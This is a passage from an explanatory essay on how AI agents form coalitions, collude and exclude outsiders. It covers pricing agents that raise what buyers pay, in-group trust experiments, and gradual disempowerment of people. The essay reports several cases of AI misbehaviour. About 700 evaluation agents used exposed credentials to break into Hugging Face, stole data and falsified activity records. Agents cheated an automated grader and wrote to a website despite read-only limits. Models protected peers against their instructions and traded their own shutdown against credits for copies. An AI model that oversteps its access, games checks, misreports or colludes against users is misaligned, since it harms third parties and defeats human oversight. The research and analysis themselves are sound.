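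These groups stayed stable despite a better offer, which is one part of lock-in. Nobody has tried to correct them from outside. Chen did not test, for instance, whether the agents would keep favouring insiders after an operator told them to stop or changed the rules so that they lost points for favouritism.

### How fast a convention forms and falls

In the last step of the trust loop, a rule spreads and becomes entrenched. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) examines this step without groups or trust scores. In each round, two randomly paired agents each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five interactions and doesn't know that it belongs to a population.

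Populations of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter and then stayed with it. With three of the four models, they settled within about 15 rounds. Success strongly reinforced a choice. In one test with Llama 3.1, agents whose first choice matched their partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, while agents whose first choice did not match switched 97.3% of the time.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference between them. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents read their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had first played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent at its first move would not have revealed this difference. The follow-up *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*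 (2026) found that interaction could magnify, create or overturn individual biases, and that the result depended on group size in ways that were hard to predict.

To see how firmly a convention held, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name. The share needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. By comparison, agents that chose the name they expected most partners to use would switch once more than half of their partners had. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of two names without any added agents.

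A convention among language-model agents can therefore be much easier to overturn than the simple theory predicts, or somewhat harder. The language models tested are now old, so the figures may not carry over to current ones. The two names also earned the same reward, so no agent lost by the change. If a convention gave one side a larger share, as in the bargaining models, that side would have a reason to resist a small group of holdouts.

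### Trusting a partner because it is similar

Agents can also favour partners they have never dealt with. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents personas and showed them wrong answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. Agents that had answered correctly on their own adopted the similar peer's wrong answer more often. Removing the persona descriptions shrank the difference. When the dissimilar peer was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a meaningless label such as Blue or Green affected which majority a model followed. These experiments tested how agents treat information from others, which can affect whom they trust. Agents that discount an outsider's report may never learn that an insider cheated that outsider.

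*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity also leads agents to cooperate. Two agents played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent always does better by refusing to cooperate, as in the donation game. Before choosing, they saw a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly they make decisions.

The donation game illustrates the reasoning behind such cooperation. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability *s* and will otherwise refuse to help. Helping then earns *sb* − *c* on average and refusing earns nothing, so helping is better when *s* > *c*/*b*, the same threshold as in Nowak's condition. This reasoning is controversial because an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, even if the two usually match. An agent that considers only what it can cause will refuse whatever the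 value of *s*.

In the game Kundu and colleagues used, the threshold is one-half. Six of the nine models never cooperated when the score was 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the score was 80%, in 70% of samples, and never when it was 100%. These cooperation rates are rough because they come from ten samples per decision.

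Many models' behaviour depended little on where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told some agents that it measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such a score as no evidence about a partner, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another, which led them to cooperate more. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement produced less than 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading one another's answers and reasoning, they achieved 62% of that gain.

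Kundu and colleagues test how perceived similarity, rather than a history of success, leads to cooperation. A low similarity score generally did not leave the dissimilar partner worse off, because all but one of the models refused to cooperate with almost everyone when the prompt did not mention similarity. The harm could be greater when the game affects someone outside it, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

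## Have cooperating AI agents harmed third parties?

In the experiments described so far, outsiders lost only points in a game. Evidence of real harm comes from two cases. Pricing programs seem to have raised what drivers pay for petrol in parts of Germany, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on a company that had no part in their task. In both cases outsiders were harmed because agents cooperated, but neither shows every step from trust among agents to an entrenched coalition.

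### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated two sellers that repeatedly set prices using a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then updates its estimate for the price it charged.

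The two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. If each charged its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but their prices settled above the competitive level. According to Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which uses a larger version of the same market, the programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. The same threat kept the two sellers colluding in the earlier calculation.

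Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In local markets with only two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. If margins had risen only because the software predicted demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that coordination may require sellers to use similar software. Margins alone can't show how the programs arrived at their prices, but the German study is still the best evidence that such programs have cost real buyers money.

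### Collusion or a failure to explore?

Some economists doubt that learning programs collude in any meaningful sense. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other, and spurious collusion, in which they fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Suppose two sellers each use a program that charges either a high or a low price. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 5 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. If the programs switch prices at the same time, the high price always earns them 10 and the low price 5, so both settle on the high price without discovering that undercutting would earn 14. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls this synchronization "spontaneous coupling".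 In one version of its model, where undercutting paid only slightly more, programs had to choose prices at random about 70% of the time to guarantee that they would end up competing. Researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less.

The problem arises because each program learns only about the price it charged. If it also worked out what the other price would have earned in the same round, it would compare 14 with 10 and undercut. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by John Asker and colleagues that trace the high prices to updating the estimate for only one price at a time, and a proof that updating all the estimates together prevents high prices.

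High prices can last because sellers collude or because they have failed to explore other prices, and buyers pay the same either way. *Learning to Charge More* models sellers whose high prices become permanent once they stop experimenting. If they have merely failed to explore, they aren't locked in in the strict sense, because a seller would gain by abandoning the high price. They are like a buyer who never tries a good new supplier, and a few well-chosen experiments could end the high prices. Genuine collusion would survive those experiments, because the other seller would punish them.

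High prices may also be a temporary stage in slow learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The main exception was a method that favours prices it has rarely tried. When paired with itself, it kept prices close to the ceiling. Q-learning wasn't among the seven, so the experiment doesn't directly repeat the work of Calvano and colleagues.

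Even if the programs would eventually reach competitive prices, buyers could overpay for a long time first. When neither program could work out what other prices would have earned, the typical pairing needed about 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices. That would take more than 1,600 years if sellers changed their prices once a day, or about 14 months if they changed them every minute.

### Language models as sellers

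Language models don't need this long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running on GPT-4 into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and its own short notes. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, without communicating. Their notes often included concerns about price wars, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this result mattered because earlier programs often needed so much training, and were so easy for competitors to exploit, that few firms might have used them.

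Bichler and colleagues also found high prices when they gave newer agents similar instructions and information. When the two products were identical, which should make undercutting very tempting, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. But in the same market, a different set-up brought prices down almost to cost. These agents saw a summary of past results instead of every round, and they decided how often to charge each price only once every 25 or 50 rounds.

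Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to find the cause. Whether an agent named a single price or gave a probability for each made little difference. Prices fell most when agents could not see their rival's price and when they received a summary instead of the full history. This fits the earlier calculation, in which better monitoring made collusion easier to sustain. Results varied widely among the five runs of each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

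The two sellers in these experiments usually run on the same model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. The "patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
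| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, as did having more than three sellers. Differences in model size were an exception, because the larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed.

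In Lee's experiment, the choice of models affected collusion more than mixing them did. Each market had four sellers running on cheap models from four companies. The experiment covered every possible market with one model, two models running two sellers each, or all four models. When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make. Four sellers on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four on a DeepSeek model captured 24%. Sellers on GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying. Mixing models made no significant difference overall, though markets with all four models were less collusive than the average single-model market.

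Buyers in Lee's market can lose more than sellers gain. The standard formula for buyers' surplus under Lee's demand curve shows that four sellers who raise their price from the competitive level of 1.33 to the monopoly level of 2.05 gain 0.48 between them, while buyers lose 0.66. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 2% to 24%. The GPT-5 nano sellers must have hurt buyers too, even though they made no extra profit, so an investigator who looked only for a profitable conspiracy would miss this harm.

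In the mixed markets, sellers on Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than those on Claude or DeepSeek. The others priced a few cents lower, and once the market had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. So one agent can keep prices up for the whole group without gaining much from it. The low response rate also weakens the idea that strict punishment always holds these groups together.

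Some agents divide a market between them instead of raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes firms, run by language models, that each came to specialise in one product, again without communicating. Specialising lowers costs when each firm keeps the product it makes more cheaply, but it also leaves buyers with less competition among sellers of each product.

Keppo and colleagues point out that firms have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is still little public data on how this affects real customers. The experiments also leave out an important part of the loop, because the sellers don't choose their partners and no new seller tries to enter. The experiments do show that agents can make buyers worse off by predicting one another's behaviour, without building a record of trust or making the kind of agreement that competition law generally targets.

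### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved far more agents and a real victim. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed it from message logs and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

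OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of test software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

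On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

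The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents gained access to files on the company's servers and then ran their own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack. In total, about 700 agents took part.

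Hugging Face lost control of part of its infrastructure. The agents took credentials and private datasets, reached private database records and code repositories, and shared some of this material on their board. The company had to lock them out on July 13. None of this would have happened without the agents, so the baseline for measuring the harm is clear. The attack doesn't seem to have helped the agents much. One coordinator sent agents to check whether the company's servers led to the test software. They found no connection, and the coordinator appeared to stop pursuing the idea.

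### How the agents organised themselves

An agent called PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of its name) took over much of the planning from the agent that had started the board. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. It gave some agents responsibility for a line of work and told others to recruit volunteers, and many agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Several other agents took on coordinating the Hugging Face attack and assigned the remaining agents to particular parts of it.

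The agents also developed rules for working together. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared resource. In one case, an owner went silent when the team needed it. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over the work, and the owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. The investigators found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts.

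Some of the group's research depended on agents that risked their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budgets and asked them to try experiments that could crash their runs. One such agent volunteered and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another had promised to help but tried to delay. A recruiter told it that the results would help hundreds of others, and it apparently went ahead. But the agent that had first proposed a way to gather information about the scorer dropped its own attempt just before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

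Few agents refused for ethical reasons, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere, but none that did.

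These findings depend partly on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. Those agents made mistakes, and the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators therefore checked what they could by hand and warned that the descriptions of individual agents might be too charitable.

### Does the incident fit the trust loop?

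Some of what happened fits the loop, which predicts that success will attract more participants and that useful rules will spread. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed this, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Agents also copied one another's rules. One agent invented a personal mailbox because the main board was too crowded, and some hours later others began making their own.

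But the agents hadn't built up trust first. Many had the same problem, an impossible task and a scorer to get past, and they began sharing work with strangers within hours. On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some started signing messages so that others could verify the sender, but by then the attack was largely over. An agent with no history could join at once, which is almost the opposite of the newcomer's position among the five purchasing agents.

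There is also no evidence of lock-in. Around 01:30 on July 12, many runs stopped together, including those of the attack's main coordinators, probably because something outside the agents ended them, and activity fell sharply. A later group did find the board and adopt the signing scheme, so some practices outlasted the agents that introduced them. And after OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on July 6, new agents built another two days later. This is worrying, but it doesn't show lock-in, because the conditions that produced the first board, including the shared system where agents could leave messages, were still in place.

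In September 2026, researchers reported a similar incident. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in June, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 472*. The agents were only allowed to read the internet, but they found a way to write to the site and used it to share answers.

Clark also describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which more agents objected. The 100 agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 71 mathematics problems. After they had solved 37 properly, one found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes agents had "solved" the other 34 by cheating. Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5% gave in after hesitating. But 24% refused and protested, while the rest never noticed. The honest agents were the outsiders harmed, because a problem disappeared from the list once a cheat had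 claimed it. They complained through a channel that nobody was monitoring. So many may have objected because they lost out themselves, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed somebody outside their group. But the two groups also ran on different models, so the comparison can't show whether that was the reason.

### Why did the agents help one another?

An agent may give up its own run for the group because it cares about the group, because it shares the others' goal and sees their success as a way to achieve it, or because it expects help in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that researchers can't tell these motives apart by watching agents cooperate, because all of them can produce the same behaviour.

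The transcripts from the incident only partly reveal the agents' motives. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. Agents that volunteered for an experiment that would end their own run probably did not expect anything in return, because nobody could repay them afterwards. But many volunteers believed their own task was already lost. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Such an agent gave up very little, so its sacrifice is weak evidence that it cared about the others.

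Perrault and Wilder designed experiments in which the explanations predict different choices. An agent earns credits for completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down. In each test it chooses among packages that set the tasks and pay for itself and for another agent. The researchers then change one part of the situation:

- *Who will know.* If the agent becomes more generous when future partners can see its choices, it probably expects something in return.
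- *What it can give.* Models tend to prefer some kinds of task to others. An agent that accepts duller work so that another can do what it prefers is giving away something less useful than credits, so shared goals or hope of repayment are weaker explanations.
- *How the prompt describes the other agent.* A "continuation" and a "fork" are both copies with the same memory. They should be equally useful, so an agent that treats them differently probably cares about how close they seem to itself.

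GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for either kind of copy, a "continuation" or a "fork", as much as its own. But it often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits and almost never did so for a fork. When its choices were public, it generally gave other agents more credits and more of their preferred tasks. It therefore seems to cooperate partly out of concern for agents it regards as close to itself and partly because of what others may do for it later. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved in a broadly similar way.

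Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other agent, and making its choices public had little effect, so its generosity had little to do with expecting something in return. The main exception was an agent that supposedly spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that agent shut down.

The researchers then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and score each model on its average number of credits. Sol and GLM became more selfish. Fable began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for other agents. So even a model that usually treats everyone well can start to favour a group when the scoring rewards it.

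Perrault and Wilder present these results mainly as a demonstration of the method, because current models change their behaviour a lot when the framing changes. Some models also noticed that the scenario was artificial. GLM mentioned this in 19% of ordinary responses, and in 46% when the prompt described the scenario as an evaluation. Such experiments are needed even when a model's reasoning can be read, since several changes in Sol's choices hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

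The experiments can't explain the Hugging Face attack directly, because most of the attackers ran on the internal model, which Perrault and Wilder didn't test. If researchers get access to it, they could apply the same framework by giving two copies opposing goals, so that one succeeds only if the other fails. A copy that had helped because of a shared goal should stop, while one that cared about its group should continue. Giving agents competing tasks might therefore prevent another such group from forming if shared goals explain the cooperation, but agents that care about their group might keep cooperating anyway.

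## Could people as a whole become the outsiders?

So far, the outsiders have been particular suppliers, customers or companies. AI agents could in principle shut out people as a whole, either because they prefer to deal with other AI systems or because people take too long to answer. The evidence for such a preference is mixed, and much of it comes from older models. But people could be excluded for being slow even if agents had no such preference. Some researchers argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state through this kind of exclusion.

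### Choosing between human and AI prose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer things described by a language model. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models from 2024. All five are now several generations old, so the results don't show how today's agents behave.

The researchers took 109 product advertisements from a shopping site and had GPT-4 reduce each one to a plain list of features. A model then wrote a new advertisement from the product's name and this list. Another model, or sometimes the same one, saw the human and AI versions together and recommended one. The researchers did something similar with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plot summaries of 250 films. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written which version. The table shows how often the models and the people chose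 the AI version.

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If language models simply wrote better, people would choose the model-written versions as often as models do. For products, people mostly preferred the human-written advertisement, while models strongly preferred the model-written one. For films with text by GPT-3.5, there was no real difference between people's and models' preferences. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

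Some models also tended to pick whichever version they saw first, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first version 80% of the time and the AI version in 90% of the remaining cases. Even if the researchers show it every pair in both orders, it will choose the AI version only 58% of the time.

Nobody told the models who had written a text, so they were responding to its content and style. A person who has a chatbot rewrite an advertisement would therefore get the same advantage. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax", which shuts out people who can't or won't pay it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, take up the same question in hiring, where employers and applicants may both use language models. In both cases the divide is between people who use AI and people who don't. Laurito and colleagues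 consider it more speculative that autonomous agents might come to marginalise people as a class.

### When agents know that the other side is human

In other experiments, researchers tell agents outright who is human. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* describes 64 agents in two groups. Agents chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. When both groups were AI agents, the agents favoured their own. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose divisions near the middle. This happened in all three versions of the game, which differed in how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained.

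The favouritism returned when agents doubted that the other side was human. The researchers suggest that models learn to favour their own group from human writing, and that a separate norm of treating people well restrains this habit only when a model recognises a person. The experiment measured only the agents' choices, so this explanation is a guess. If the result holds outside the laboratory, it matters whatever the explanation, because an agent that trades online usually sees only an account and some messages. It may therefore doubt that the other side is human, especially when a person negotiates through software.

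*LLMs Trust Their Own* tests whose answers models accept. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one, depending on what the researchers told them about the seven participants.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of models' answers that followed |
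|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, as opposed to humans | 17.4% |
| Humans, as opposed to AI assistants | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| Models from another family | 6.9% |

The models gave AI assistants extra credit, but they didn't clearly discount people, since the drop from 13.3% to 11.8% could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may have assumed participants without a label were human.

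When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and most differences between groups became too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that reason before they act may therefore show little of this bias. The researchers point out that companies may still use smaller models without reasoning to save money.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that whether models favored humans or algorithms depended on how they were asked. In mid-2024, the researchers had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by each,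 along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor in half of the trials. When the task was to predict how well students would do, however, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. These models usually bet on whichever predictor had the better record, with only a slight lean towards the algorithm, and their trust ratings were close to even. Much of the bias had disappeared in a year and a half, apparently because the newer models were better at comparing track records.

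An algorithm also isn't necessarily an AI agent. When Bo and colleagues changed the word "algorithm" to "LLM agent" in the 2024 ratings, the models trusted it less, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for other AI agents. Models do seem to overrate AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that they predict about 10% higher pay for the same job under an AI-related title, but this finding concerns their view of a field rather than their choice of partner.

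There is decent evidence that some models have preferred AI prose and given AI peers a little more credit. There is no good evidence that current models generally prefer AI partners to people who work equally well and equally fast, although in practice people are usually slower.

### Too slow to be worth waiting for

Suppose an agent can get a job done by a person, whose work is worth 12 to its owner, or by another AI system, whose work is worth 10. The person takes longer, and the delay costs *d*. The agent will choose the AI system when

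12 − *d* < 10

that is, when *d* is more than 2. If the agent also adds a bonus β for its own kind, it will choose the AI system when

12 − *d* < 10 + β

so it drops the person once *d* exceeds 2 − β.

If each hour of delay counts 0.5 against using the person, an unbiased agent will wait up to four hours. An agent with a bonus of 1 will wait only two hours, and one with a bonus above 2 won't use the person even if there is no delay. Researchers could measure the bonus by lengthening the delay until agents stopped waiting for the person. If agents stopped at three hours instead of four, the bonus would be 0.5. The experiments above involved no delays, so they could detect a bias but not show how it compares with the effect of waiting.

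An owner has good reason to correct a biased agent, because the bias can lose the owner money. Suppose the AI system's work is worth 10 to the owner, and the agent's bias adds a bonus of 1. If the delay from using a person costs 1.5, the person's work is worth 10.5. The agent still picks the system, because it values the system at 11, and the owner loses 0.5. A competitor with an unbiased agent would do better. But if the delay costs 3, the person's work is worth only 9, and the owner gains 1 when the agent drops the person. An unbiased agent would make the same choice, and a firm that insisted on using people would give up 1 on every job. Competition between firms therefore discourages excluding people out of bias but encourages excluding them for being slower.

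People can also fall behind without getting any slower. Suppose the agent handles one job at a time and always has another waiting. If an AI partner takes an hour, the agent earns 10 an hour, and the person's 12 is better only if the person finishes within 72 minutes. If AI partners speed up to one minute, the person has to finish within 72 seconds. Software can often work on other jobs while it waits, and then this limit doesn't apply. The limit matters most where jobs depend on one another, because one late answer delays everything after it.

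This kind of exclusion can outlast its cause. Suppose better tools reduce the value lost to the person's delay from 3 to 1. The person's work is now worth 11 and the AI system's is still worth 10, but an agent that no longer tries people won't find out, just as the five buyers never learned about the new supplier. By then the agent will also have a long history with its AI partners, and in the experiments described earlier, such a history made agents on most models favour their own group more. An agent that began with no bias could acquire one this way.

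### From fewer dealings to less power

Losing a job to a faster partner is an ordinary misfortune, and the customers may gain from it. It takes a longer argument to get from there to people as a whole losing out for good. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make that argument for the economy, culture and the state. The part that concerns AI agents' dealings with one another runs roughly as follows:

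1. AI systems deal more and more with one another, because that is faster and cheaper.
2. The economy and the state need people less.
3. People's bargaining power falls, because they have less to withhold.
4. Institutions that used to correct such problems no longer do so, and the loss becomes permanent.

No AI system has to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight of their AI systems to fall behind firms that let the systems choose investments and suppliers. The cautious firms then have to give up that oversight or lose their business. The agents in the delay example behave the same way, and each is doing what its owner wants.

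People currently matter to the economy as workers and customers. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do those other tasks too. People would then lose their pay, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

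This could be hard to foresee. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

If people were needed less, they would also have less political power. Strikes work because employers need workers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In the bargaining models described earlier, the side that loses less when talks fail usually gets the larger share. An employer whose AI systems keep working through a strike loses very little. Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world parallel is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments can keep the army and the elite loyal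 by sharing the money with them, and have less reason to listen to everybody else.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one, as a government might by regulating a market. The failing institution can influence the healthy one instead, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. And companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to hand work to AI, so they may all weaken together.

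In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich, or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford basic necessities.

In both outcomes people suffer exclusion and lock-in, but there may be no coalition in the usual sense. It would be enough that no single firm gains by going back to slower human partners, even if AI systems share no protocol for dealing with people and no firm intends any harm.

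The argument is a forecast based on incentives and historical parallels, and people are still necessary for now. Labour's steady share of income is evidence that earlier technology did not make them unnecessary. Some steps in the argument are better supported than others. The pressure to prefer faster partners follows from simple arithmetic, and rentier states give some support to the idea that people's influence depends on being needed. The claim that every institution will fail at once has the least support.

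### Agents work for people

AI agents normally act for human owners. If purchasing agents replace human sales staff with faster software, the companies still belong to people, who keep the savings. According to this reply, people need not lose power even if the economy needs less human work. Someone who lives on investments already has influence without working.

That is true of owners, but the people who gain may not be the people who lose. In the delay example, the owner gains 1 each time the agent drops a person, and that person loses the job. If ownership is spread widely, most people may gain more than they lose. If a few people own nearly everything, the rest are outsiders to a system that serves its owners. Kulveit and colleagues accept, as their milder outcome, that people might keep their wealth through shares, redistribution or a basic income. But they doubt that people could keep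 up with the decisions their wealth paid for, because AI systems would make too many of them too fast.

The reply also assumes that agents are loyal. A shopping assistant that picks a product because an AI wrote its advertisement isn't serving its user well. In the experiment, both advertisements described the same product, so a bad choice did no harm, but a real user could end up with a worse product. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models its researchers tested sometimes protected another model even when this went against their instructions, more so if that model had been cooperative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving OpenAI either.

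Better training might make agents more loyal to their owners, which would be good in itself. But it would do little to prevent exclusion based on speed, because even a perfectly loyal agent would drop a slower partner when its owner profits from it.

### AI systems have conflicting aims

People who fear that AI systems will side with one another against humanity often imagine them as a single bloc. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that answer questions, and that collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles. In a post adapting this argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely self-interested system.

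Variety among AI systems makes it harder for them to deceive people together. Suppose people rely on twenty AI systems to check one another's work, and a plan to deceive people succeeds only if all twenty go along with it. Each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the plan succeeds about 12% of the time. With only two independent systems, it succeeds 81% of the time. If the systems are copies of one model that always decide alike, it succeeds 90% of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

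Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't form one bloc. The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* followed a wrong majority from another model family only 6.9% of the time, less often than they followed a wrong human majority. In the pricing experiments described earlier, most differences between the sellers lowered prices, though differences in model size did not. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model. This fits the idea that similar systems cooperate more easily, but there may have been few agents on other models that could join.

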